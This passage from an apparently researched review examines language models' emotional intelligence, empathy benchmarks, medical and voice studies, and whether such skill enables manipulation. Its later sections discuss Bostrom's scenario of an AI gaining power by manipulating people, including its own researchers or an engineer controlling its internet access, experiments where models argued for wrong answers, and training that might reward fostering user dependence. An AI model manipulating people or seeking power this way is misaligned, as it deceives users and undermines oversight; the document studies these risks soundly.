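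In the other experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either superficial or personal questions. Its style of replying mattered more than the depth of the questions. Personal questions increased closeness only indirectly, by leading people to disclose more. This gave a supportive chatbot more to respond to, and people then felt better understood. If responsiveness has this much influence, the prewritten answers in the Fast Friends studies left out an important part of how people grow close. But Telari's team didn't include human partners, so their experiments can't show whether a person or a chatbot responds better.

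### Recognising an emotion and replying to it

A model that can name an emotion may not write a good reply to someone who feels it. Lv and colleagues measured both skills in nine models with FACET, a test of 480 items in Chinese and English. On the 300 items with right answers, the model identifies openly expressed or hidden emotions, predicts how someone will feel, chooses a suitable response to a social dilemma, or judges how severe a suicide risk is. On the rest, it writes a reply to a distressed person, and a judge compares the models' replies in pairs. A model's dialogue rating rises when its reply wins, as a chess player's rating does after a win.

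| Model (English version) | Right answers | Rank | Dialogue rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1 | 1,041 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 2 | 949 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 3 | 1,079 | 6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 4 | 1,080 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 5 | 1,089 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 6 | 1,263 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 7 | 1,164 | 2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 8 | 1,150 | 3 |
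| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 9 | 891 | 9 |

The correlation between models' scores on the items with right answers and their scores in dialogue is about −0.08 in English and −0.25 in Chinese. In Chinese, GPT-5 came second on those items and last in dialogue. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but there is no sign in the data that better recognition leads to better replies.

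The "dialogue" consisted of a single reply from each model, to which nobody responded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models under test, judged the replies without knowing which model had written each one. In a trial on 75 questions, its agreement with three psychologists was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Style seems to explain much of GPT-5's poor result. Its English replies ranked second for helping people regulate their emotions but last for sounding natural, and the judge had instructions to penalise long replies and formatted lists. In one example, a woman said she had prepared an anniversary dinner and her husband came home late without a present. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and several possible solutions. Doubao pointed out that he had remembered an occasion in a colleague's life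 but forgotten the anniversary. A reader might well prefer Doubao's reply, but GPT-5 could still have understood the problem.

Hidden emotions were the hardest to recognise. In one item, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his messages with an ex-girlfriend. He says he was just cleaning up his phone, and she answers that since he and his ex are chatting so happily, perhaps she should keep out of the way. The correct answer is dissatisfaction and anger. No model got more than 38.33% of these items right in English, and GPT-5 scored 32%.

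The 38% is less bad than it looks, because models had to choose from 62 labels, including near-synonyms such as annoyance, irritability, frustration and dissatisfaction, and only an exact match counted. A third of the hidden-emotion items required more than one label. The best models reached 57% to 58% in Chinese, and the researchers had selected the labels partly for their relevance to how Chinese speakers express emotion, so some of the difficulty in English may come from the labels. Lv and colleagues report no human scores on the items, so we can't tell from the 38% whether models read hidden emotions worse than people do.

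### The next turn in a support conversation

*HEART* (2026) gives people and models the same task, which is to write the supporter's next message in a conversation with someone in difficulty. It uses 300 unfinished conversations about problems such as grief, debt and conflict at home. Most come from an existing collection in which crowd workers played both roles. Twelve people, some of them clinicians, and 16 models wrote messages of one to three sentences, with three human versions for each conversation. Other people then compared pairs of messages without knowing who had written them.

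These raters chose the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons between a model and a person, chose the human's in 35.8%, and called the rest a tie. Excluding ties, models won about 57% of the time. This lead is much smaller than in most comparisons with physicians, although the 16 models included some weak ones. The short format also removed differences in length, and the human writers knew they were supposed to be supportive.

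Eight of the 16 models ranked above the best human messages, which were apparently the top-scoring of the three written for each conversation. This counts somewhat against Mark Thornton's averaging explanation, but the best of only three messages is not a demanding standard. An independent replication would be useful because Hippocratic AI, a company that sells healthcare chatbots, helped create the benchmark and its model came second.

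The messages that the original supporters typed during the conversations ranked lowest, winning only 11% of their comparisons. Those supporters were crowd workers with brief training, so they may have been less skilled than the later writers. But they were also the only ones writing to somebody who was waiting for an answer. The later writers and the models could study a fixed text and perfect one message. Raters in these studies may be partly rewarding careful composition, which live conversation leaves little time for.

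When the person being supported was hostile, the leading models lost their advantage and did about as well as the average human. The researchers tested this by having a language model rewrite that person's messages in 20 conversations to be angry, sceptical or resistant to help. Human supporters more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked in other conversations. The sample was small. Again, nobody reacted to the replies, so the test can't show whether naming the tension would have calmed the person down.

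GPT-5 came first in *HEART* but last or next to last for dialogue in FACET. *HEART*'s instruction to write no more than three sentences probably helped, because it left no room for lists of options. The two benchmarks also used different judges and criteria. FACET's conclusion that GPT-5 recognises emotions well but handles dialogue badly may therefore apply only to its usual style of reply, which a short instruction can change. In *HEART*, models' rank-based ratings also had a correlation of 0.70 with their general ability, measured by a set of tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

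A model judge is a reasonable substitute for a proxy rater, with the same limits. In *HEART*, model judges agreed with human raters on 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as human raters agreed with one another (79.5%). When the human raters were divided, agreement with the models fell to 61%, and the models tended to prefer warm messages that could have fitted any conversation.

### Medical consultations

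Google has tested its AI system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in whole consultations, where it must ask questions, follow up on the answers and explain what might be wrong. In earlier text-chat studies with actors playing the patients, AI systems including AMIE matched or exceeded physicians in perceived empathy. Those studies may have underestimated the physicians, who are more used to talking to patients than typing to them.

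In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the physicians a more familiar setting. Fifteen professional actors played patients in 100 scenarios. Each scenario included one consultation with AMIE by video, one with AMIE by text and one with a primary care physician by video. AMIE had no face on screen, and the ten physicians kept their cameras off so that appearance would not affect the ratings. The actors rated each consultation, and 20 other physicians assessed the recordings and transcripts. The table shows all ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

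| Rater and quality | AMIE, video | Physicians, video | AMIE, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors:** empathy | 76 | 69 | 70 |
| Caring and commitment | 97 | 89 | 86 |
| Feeling understood | 90 | 88 | 81 |
| Building rapport | 81 | 82 | 66 |
| Building partnership | 66 | 74 | 55 |
| Interest in the patient as a person | 67 | 77 | 57 |
| **Assessing physicians:** empathy | 82 | 71 | 79 |
| Active listening | 82 | 68 | 75 |
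| Fostering the relationship | 80 | 69 | 74 |

None of the differences between AMIE by video and the physicians was statistically significant in the actors' ratings shown here, but all three were significant in the assessing physicians' ratings. The actors, who took part in the conversations, saw less difference between AMIE and the doctors than the assessing physicians, who watched afterwards. The actors' averages also suggest that AMIE may be better at expressing care and physicians better at taking an interest in the person, which a bigger study could test.

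AMIE's consultations and the physicians' both lasted about nine minutes, so time pressure can't explain these results as it might for physicians' replies on Reddit. In interviews, actors said AMIE never seemed to rush them, but they preferred the physicians for conversational rhythm and personal connection. They would accept AI for minor complaints but wanted a human for serious ones. Turning the cameras off probably put the physicians at a disadvantage, since a doctor can show concern with a look or a nod.

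*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients instead of actors. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients discussed their symptoms with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. Most patients rated the conversation favourably on nearly every question, and their attitudes to AI improved and remained better after they had seen their own clinician. In interviews, many called AMIE empathetic and said it made them feel understood. Their ratings were least favourable for confidentiality and for honesty and trustworthiness.

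This study doesn't show whether AMIE is more empathetic than a physician, because no patient had an equivalent conversation with a person. The patients were paid volunteers, and the researchers excluded anyone seeking help for a mental health problem. Patients gave their ratings after the supervising physician had discussed the chat with them, which may have raised the scores. Like the actors, the patients tended to give lower ratings than the observers, in this case physicians who read the chats, on questions that both groups answered.

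Among the clinicians who saw these patients next, 75% of those who had read AMIE's summary or transcript and returned a survey found it helpful. In interviews, several said that patients arrived with their thoughts organized, which left more of the visit for counselling. Brodeur and colleagues also report a worry among the supervising physicians that such a system might validate an anxious patient's fears too readily.

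### Faces and voices

The five emotional intelligence tests on which models had a large lead were all in writing. Some evidence on faces comes from *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024), which included a test with 36 photographs of the area around people's eyes, each with four possible descriptions. ChatGPT-4 got 26 and 27 right in two attempts, about as many as people usually do. Bard got 10 and 12, close to the nine expected from guessing.

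A clear expression in a still photograph is easier to read than a moving face in a conversation. While developing AMIE's video version, Nagda and colleagues tested it on short clips and had another model score its responses. It scored 88% on signs of pain but only 29% on a patient's emotional state, expressiveness and whether their mood matched what they were saying. The paper gives no human result for comparison. The assessing physicians still rated AMIE as more empathetic than human doctors, although it apparently missed much of what patients' faces and voices conveyed, so a system can sound empathetic by responding well to words alone.

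Voice systems have a similar weakness. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026) tested models on recordings in which the words often revealed the emotion, and the models were right 73.3% of the time on average.

Accuracy fell to 19.6% on two other collections, where actors read the same sentences with different emotions, because the models had mostly been inferring the emotion from the words. Guessing would score around 15%, since those collections contain six or seven emotions.

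People also misjudge emotion in speech. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), listeners correctly judged the emotion in a single utterance between 54% and 100% of the time, with a median of 63%. The median rose to 90% when they listened for a change of emotion during a conversation. Google's Gemini models did well at matching items but fell towards chance when choosing between a pair. In another test, however, comparison helped. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports that models are much better at comparing the emotion in two clips than at naming the emotion in one.

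Hearing an emotion is only useful if the system acts on it. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial voice systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, in three situations where a decision should depend on how the caller sounds. All four based their decisions on the words, even though three could reliably identify the distress, fear or sarcasm when the researchers asked about it directly. If a caller says "I'm fine" while crying, such a system may detect the crying and still proceed as if the caller were fine. Telling the systems to pay attention to tone helped only partly and inconsistently.

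*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) separates failures to hear from failures to act by telling the model what it should have heard. Given a one-word label, Gemini 3.7 Flash responded correctly to every background sound that mattered and to 97% of cases with a second voice on the line, but to only 59% of cases involving emotion or sarcasm. A fuller description of the voice and an explicit rule about what to do raised its score on one set of emotional calls from 40% to 83%, but it still did worse on these than on other kinds of information. The models therefore also give too little weight to a caller's emotional state, which better hearing alone would not fix.

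*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) cites research that points to the same gap inside the models, which retain information about speaking style after processing the sound but make little use of it in their answers. It also notes that most tests use acted or exaggerated speech and that few vary the words and the voice independently. A model may be right to ignore mild irritation during an ordinary task, so researchers need to distinguish ignoring it from failing to detect it.

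Written tests also leave out the difficulty of timing a reply. People typically leave about a fifth of a second between one speaker and the next, according to research cited in *HEART*, and longer delays can make a supportive answer seem less sincere. AMIE's video version took 2.6 seconds on average to reply, and its silences sometimes confused the actors.

### Do people end up better off?

A person who finds a reply empathetic may still be just as depressed or lonely a month later. The most direct evidence of benefit comes from a trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, by about 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations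 for depression and anxiety. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because the people on it receive nothing and know it. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist or with a less empathetic version of the chatbot. It therefore shows that the treatment as a whole helped, but not whether warmth, therapeutic exercises, regular attention or the expectation of improving was responsible. Therabot was also supervised more closely than an ordinary chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues mention that staff monitored all its responses and contacted patients when a response was inappropriate or raised a safety concern.

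Research on loneliness comes closer to testing whether feeling understood is what helps. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The benefit recurred over a week of use. How heard people felt explained more of the reduction than how capable the chatbot seemed. This supports a link between perceived empathy and benefit, although people whose mood has just improved may also remember the chatbot as a better listener. Telari's experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decided who got the warm version, but they measured belonging only at the end of one short chat.

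Longer use may have different effects. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it was by voice or text, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used it more.

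## Does emotional skill imply the ability to manipulate?

Knowing what frightens or comforts people is useful both for helping them and for exploiting them. But high scores on emotional intelligence tests are only weak evidence that a model can manipulate anyone, because manipulation also requires things that written tests do not measure. People with higher scores tend to have slightly less manipulative attitudes, but there is little reason to expect the same of models.

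### The argument that an AI could gain power through people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a very capable AI could gain power by manipulating people. He counted social manipulation among a few "superpowers" especially useful to an AI trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the book's chapter on these superpowers, also lists intelligence amplification (making itself more intelligent) and strategising (pursuing distant goals and overcoming opposition). One superpower might be enough to gain the others. For example, *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI with extreme social skill could get human AI researchers to help improve it.

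The test results can support either side of this argument. Six models outscored people at choosing effective ways to manage emotions, which looks like an early form of the skill Bostrom had in mind. However, GPT-5 recognised emotions well in FACET but wrote some of the least-liked replies, which suggests that knowledge about feelings does not guarantee social skill.

Neither result is much evidence for or against Bostrom's claim, which concerned abilities far beyond those of any human. Outscoring a group of undergraduates is a much lower standard. Poor social skill in current models isn't very reassuring either, because, according to the reading guide, an AI with strong research skills might build the social skills it lacked.

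### From knowing about emotions to changing behaviour

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to trick an accounts clerk into paying a false invoice. An emotional approach would involve five steps.

| Step | In the example | What the tests and ratings cover |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what people in general feel | Employees fear blame for costly mistakes | The five emotional intelligence tests measure this directly |
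| Reading this person | This clerk is anxious, not bored or suspicious | Partly: test questions describe the relevant facts in writing |
| Choosing words that move them | A message increases the anxiety and offers a quick way out | Partly: tests ask for the best option on a list, and raters judge how caring a text seems |
| Being trusted | The clerk believes a manager sent the message | Indirectly, through ratings of closeness and of feeling heard |
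| Changing what they do | The clerk makes the payment | Not covered |

The last gap is the most important. Even a perfect empathy rating would not show whether a message changes behaviour, because someone can find a charity's letter very touching and still not donate.

The test questions also involve helpful aims. In the STEM question about Surbhi, the lonely new employee, the best answer is the one most likely to improve his situation. A manipulator might want to know how to keep him lonely and dependent on one colleague. Knowing what helps someone probably makes it easier to work out what would harm them, but no item on the five tests measures this.

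A manipulator doesn't need to be good at every step. A fraudster who can send the same message to thousands of people has no need to read any of them well. If each message succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success among *n* people is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A message that persuades one recipient in a thousand has a 63% chance of persuading at least one person if it is sent to 1,000. Persuading one particular person, such as an engineer who controls an AI's access to the internet, is much harder and depends more on reading that person correctly.

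A low emotional intelligence score would not rule out manipulation either. A false invoice can fool a clerk just by looking genuine, whatever the clerk is feeling.

### Emotional intelligence and manipulativeness in people

Psychologists have mostly studied this question through Machiavellianism, a personality trait. Highly Machiavellian people believe that manipulating others works, and they put expediency ahead of principle. Questionnaires measure the trait with statements such as "anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble".

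*Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation* (Austin, Farrelly and colleagues, 2007) found that more Machiavellian people scored lower on emotional intelligence, both on an ability test and in self-reports. The paper also introduced a questionnaire on emotional manipulation, or using emotional skills to get what one wants from others. Scores on this questionnaire rose with Machiavellianism but were unrelated to emotional intelligence. A review, *Does Emotional Intelligence have a “Dark” Side?* (Davis and Nichols, 2016), reports that one sample of 199 people took the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test and a self-report questionnaire, and another of 341 took only a self-report questionnaire.

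Austin and colleagues point out that their results show who approves of manipulation, not who succeeds at it. Skilled and unskilled manipulators could give the same answers.

Nagler, Reiter and colleagues (2014), in *Is there a “dark intelligence”?*, gave 594 people the same manipulation questionnaire but measured emotional skill only by self-report, which is a poor guide to ability. Manipulation correlated −0.03 with sensitivity to other people's emotions, 0.20 with control over one's own emotional displays, and 0.55 with Machiavellianism.

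The evidence is weak for that paper's subtitle, which states that "dark personalities" use emotional intelligence to manipulate others. Nagler and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a skill and a dark trait (Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy) to see whether the trait strengthened the link between the skill and manipulation. Four were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance, and the researchers discounted one of the four after a closer look. Each of the four explained at most about 1% of the variation in manipulation.

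Some self-report studies find a stronger link. Davis and Nichols's review cites one with a correlation of 0.29 between emotional intelligence and manipulation, though it was only 0.07 among women. People who think they are good with emotions may also think they are good at influencing others, and they could be wrong about both. The review is a poor guide to how common such links are, because it looked for harmful effects and excluded 14 studies that reported no significant ones.

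*The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 studies without that restriction. The correlations in the table are corrected for measurement error.

| Trait | Ability tests | Self-reports | People in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.31 | −0.27 | 4,748 |
| Psychopathy | −0.21 | −0.16 | 5,725 |
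| Narcissism | −0.10 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | 5,297 |

Other measures of emotional skill give results in the same direction. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis of empathy, reports that cognitive empathy correlates at −0.09 with Machiavellianism and −0.23 with psychopathy. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* cites many studies in which people with stronger dark traits were worse at recognising emotions. *Emotional intelligence and the dark triad* (Haag, Poirier and Bellinghausen, 2024) reports that among 231 French managers who took an ability test, the more skilled half were less Machiavellian (*d* = 0.30).

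Miao and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the idea that emotional intelligence has a dark side. The correlations do show that emotionally skilled people are, on average, less inclined to manipulate, but many people have both the skill and the inclination. If both scores follow a bell curve and correlate at ρ, the share of people with above-average Machiavellianism who also have above-average emotional intelligence is

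1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = −0.31 this is 40%, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The true figure could be higher, because Machiavellianism scores depend on honest answers, and an emotionally skilled manipulator may be better at seeing which answers look bad.

### The same skill with different motives

Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011), in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, asked whether knowing how to regulate emotions strengthens whatever motives a person already has. Their first study looked at helpful motives. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, participants said how central kindness and compassion were to their sense of self, then chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Taking more points improved their chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People with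 a stronger moral identity were more generous, and the link was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotions.

The second study, of 252 people, looked at harmful motives. Government Executive's *The Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence* (2014) describes them as university employees who were tested on how well they knew effective ways to manage emotions. They also reported how Machiavellian they were and whether they had ever done things such as publicly embarrassing someone at work. More Machiavellian employees reported treating coworkers worse, and the link was again stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions.

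A simple version of the statistical model shows what this result means:

H = b₀ + b₁M + b₂K + b₃MK

Côté and colleagues found that the effect of emotion-regulation knowledge on harmful behaviour depends on a person's motives. The more Machiavellian the person, the more an extra standard deviation of knowledge raises expected harmful behaviour, or the less it lowers it.

As an invented example, suppose b₂ is −0.1 and b₃ is 0.1. For someone of average Machiavellianism, extra knowledge goes with less harmful behaviour (−0.1). For someone one standard deviation above average, it makes no difference, and above that level it goes with more harm. In the real study, the direct link, b₂, is uncertain because Davis and Nichols describe it as negative in their table but absent in their text. Neither version suggests that emotional knowledge makes people in general behave worse.

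Côté's own summary is that "emotional intelligence is not character." He compares it to verbal or mathematical skill, which people can use for moral or selfish goals. Government Executive overstates the result by presenting it as evidence that emotional intelligence becomes "a weapon for manipulating others" in people with selfish motives. Publicly embarrassing a coworker is cruel but need not involve manipulation, and a skilled manipulator might avoid doing it.

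A negotiation experiment comes closer to measuring influence. In *Sense and sensibility*, Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017) paired 130 people at a Swiss university as recruiters and employees to negotiate eight terms of a job contract, such as salary and holidays. Participants earned money for their own points, so they had a reason to exploit their partner. They had already taken the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test and a test of recognising emotions in short videos.

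Recruiters who were better at recognising emotions negotiated deals worth more in total, but the extra value went to the employees rather than to the recruiters themselves. Partners also tended to find good emotion readers more cooperative and likeable. A general reasoning test did not predict the gains.

This doesn't show that skilled negotiators can't exploit people. They may have cared more about getting on with their partner than about a few extra francs. Schlegel and colleagues mention an earlier study of business students in which better emotion readers earned slightly more for themselves, though the evidence was marginal. The researchers suggest that those students may have been more motivated to win.

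In a study of 100 people that Davis and Nichols describe, those who rated their own emotional skills more highly faked emotions more convincingly and for longer, but they were no better at hiding emotions they felt.

### Capacity and disposition

The human studies involve both whether someone can manipulate others and whether they are inclined to. Hyde and Grieve (2014), in *Able and willing*, gave 234 people two versions of the manipulation questionnaire, one about their ability to manipulate others and one about their willingness. The answers formed two factors, ability and willingness. Callousness and deceitfulness predicted both, while impulsive and antisocial traits predicted only willingness. Because the answers are self-reported, the ability factor measures how able people think they are, which may differ from how able they are.

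In a language model, capacity and disposition can differ much more. A model's training text includes the methods of con artists as well as counsellors. A developer can train a model to refuse to write threatening messages without removing what it has learned about fear. A refusal is therefore evidence of the model's disposition but only weak evidence of its capacity.

In people, emotional skill correlates negatively with Machiavellianism, but the reason for this may not hold for models. Haag and colleagues suggest that empathy discourages people from hurting others because they would feel some of the pain they caused. Neither test scores nor empathy ratings show that a model has any such restraint. If a model behaves well, it is more likely because its developer trained it to.

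Training and instructions can also quickly change how a model tends to behave. Ibrahim and colleagues made five models noticeably warmer by retraining them, and PaLM 2 posed as a student when researchers asked it to. Neither case involved an attempt to exploit anyone, but both show that a model's usual behavior is a poor guide to what it can do with different training or instructions.

In the study by Côté and colleagues, the emotional knowledge and the selfish aim belonged to the same person. A chatbot can aid manipulation without having a selfish aim itself, because a fraudster who already has one can ask it for the knowledge. Unless the model refuses, a Machiavellian person with little emotional skill could then manipulate others more effectively than the correlations found in humans would suggest.

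Preference training could also lead a model to influence people in harmful ways without anyone intending it. If answers that make users dependent are rewarded, the model could learn to give them without any plan to create dependence.

### Does emotional skill rise with general capability?

The evidence suggests that emotional skill often improves, though unevenly, as models become more capable in general. Developers may therefore produce more socially skilled models even when they are only trying to improve coding or mathematics.

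In the meta-analysis by Howcroft and colleagues, GPT-3.5 outscored health workers on empathy by 0.51 standard deviations and GPT-4 by 1.03, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The published heterogeneity between the two groups of studies (an I² of 49.4%) implies a *p*-value of about 0.16 and a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.2 to 1.2, so the data are compatible with both no improvement and a very large one. The two groups also used different questions and different human writers.

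Comparing models on the same questions avoids that problem. Howcroft and colleagues left one study of cancer questions out of the pooled result. In that study, Claude received the highest empathy ratings, followed by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and then the physicians. This is consistent with stronger models writing more empathetic text, but one set of questions can't establish a general trend.

Lv and colleagues argue that emotional skills "do not scale uniformly with general intelligence or model size" and depend more on how developers train a model to behave. Their results varied widely between skills. In Chinese, the nine models scored from 34% to 77% at judging how serious a suicide risk was, but from 59% to 70% at choosing a suitable response to a social dilemma. A model's rank on one skill did not reliably predict its rank on another.

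The study is less informative about size because the nine models came from different developers and also differed in training data and style. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to test small and large versions of the same model with the same later training.

Other results point to a closer link. Models with more general ability tended to rank higher in *HEART*, and several small models scored far below the best large ones on the STEU. These findings are compatible with Lv and colleagues' claim, because general capability may help a model work out what someone feels, while later training determines whether it answers with sympathy or a list of options. If so, a developer could make a capable model much more appealing by changing its style, without improving its understanding of emotions.

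### What a ceiling on a human test hides

Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer register improvement. A simple model of test-taking shows how much this can hide. Let θ be a test-taker's skill and b the difficulty of a question, on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose one model has a skill of 3 and another a skill of 5, and both take a 42-question test where every question has a difficulty of 0. The first model would average 40.0 correct answers and the second 41.7, a gap that is easy to dismiss as chance. But on questions with a difficulty of 5, the first would answer 12% correctly and the second 50%.

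Two chatbots have already come close to full marks on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale. The five tests in the 2025 comparison left more room for higher scores, but models may be unable to earn some of the remaining marks because an answer key can mark a reasonable answer as wrong.

Harder questions of the same kind would only partly solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which answers are correct. An answer key based on what most people choose can't reward an insight that most people lack. A key written by experts has a similar limit, because if a model found a way of calming or frightening people that no expert had thought of, a multiple-choice test wouldn't include it as an option.

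A test's scoring ceiling can make a model look less skilled than it is, but it is not evidence of hidden superhuman skill. A model that scores 98% might be slightly better than the best human test-takers or far better. To find out which, researchers need to measure what people do after talking to the model, since that does not require an expert to know the most effective words in advance.

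## Are language models effective at manipulating people when this is tested directly?

Experiments show that language models can change what people believe and do, and in some, a model was more effective than people paid to persuade. The effect seems to come mostly from facts, confident wording and curiosity. None of the experiments isolates the effect of emotional insight, and emotional appeals usually did worse than plainer methods.

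Most of this research concerns persuasion, which includes changing people's minds with accurate facts and good reasons. Manipulation is narrower, because it works by deceiving people or exploiting their emotions or weaknesses.

### Models against human persuaders

Averaged across experiments, models and people are about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a standardised mean difference of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model, the topic and the design of the conversation together explained 82% of the variation between studies, though this figure is rough because the number of studies was small.

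In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran live debates with 900 people. Each debated either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned the sides at random and asked participants to rate their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

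When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. An odds ratio of 1.81 means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in

1.81/(1 + 1.81) = 64%

of comparisons. Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, which could easily be chance.

The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrects a calculation error, and the *p*-value for this comparison rises from 0.04 to 0.07. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that personalisation helped.

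GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and facts, whereas the human debaters expressed more support and trust, told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent, so GPT-4's success doesn't seem to have come from warmth. Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards its position. This correlation doesn't show that the belief made them easier to persuade, because a well-written argument might both persuade people and make them suspect an AI.

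The format probably favoured GPT-4. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that people had only a few minutes per stage and might not have believed the side they had to argue. Debating also tended to move participants further towards their assigned side, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with access to their personal details, so part of GPT-4's advantage was that it prevented this shift.

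### Paid persuaders and wrong answers

A quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of deception. In it, 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for each success. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its advice might not help.

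| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right option | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that, Claude's misleading arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders' did (8 points). Overall, quiz takers chose the option Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the option a human argued for 59.9% of the time. The difference is a *d* of about 0.38, which means that a random person paired with Claude had a 61% chance of complying more often than a random person paired with a human.

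Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, which would leave it around 4 points ahead by the tenth. The lead shrank mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, and their compliance averaged 73% before this and 61% afterwards. Compliance hardly changed among people who had the same experience with a human persuader. Those who faced Claude seem to have learned to distrust it, though this is easier in a ten-question quiz than in a friendship where nobody reveals the truth.

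A second model, DeepSeek v3, did less well. It was no more persuasive than people overall, but it was better at getting quiz takers to choose wrong answers (35% compared with 28%). The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison was not randomised.

Liu and colleagues also examined whether wording explained Claude's lead. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. Claude also used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", which statistically accounted for about 1.4 points of its nearly 8-point lead. More positive wording was associated with higher compliance, but Claude's messages were no more positive than people's, so emotional tone can't explain its advantage. A word count would miss subtler emotional skill, but a quiz on trivia and optical illusions offers little chance to use it.

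### Facts and feelings in political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, and its team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. To compare several possible sources of persuasive power, they had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. On average, a chat moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to a group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

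| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Personalisation added only 0.4 points, about a twentieth of the average effect, even when the models received people's explanations of their views along with demographic and political details. But a model without such a profile can still respond to what someone writes during the chat, so this figure understates how much models may gain from adapting to a person.

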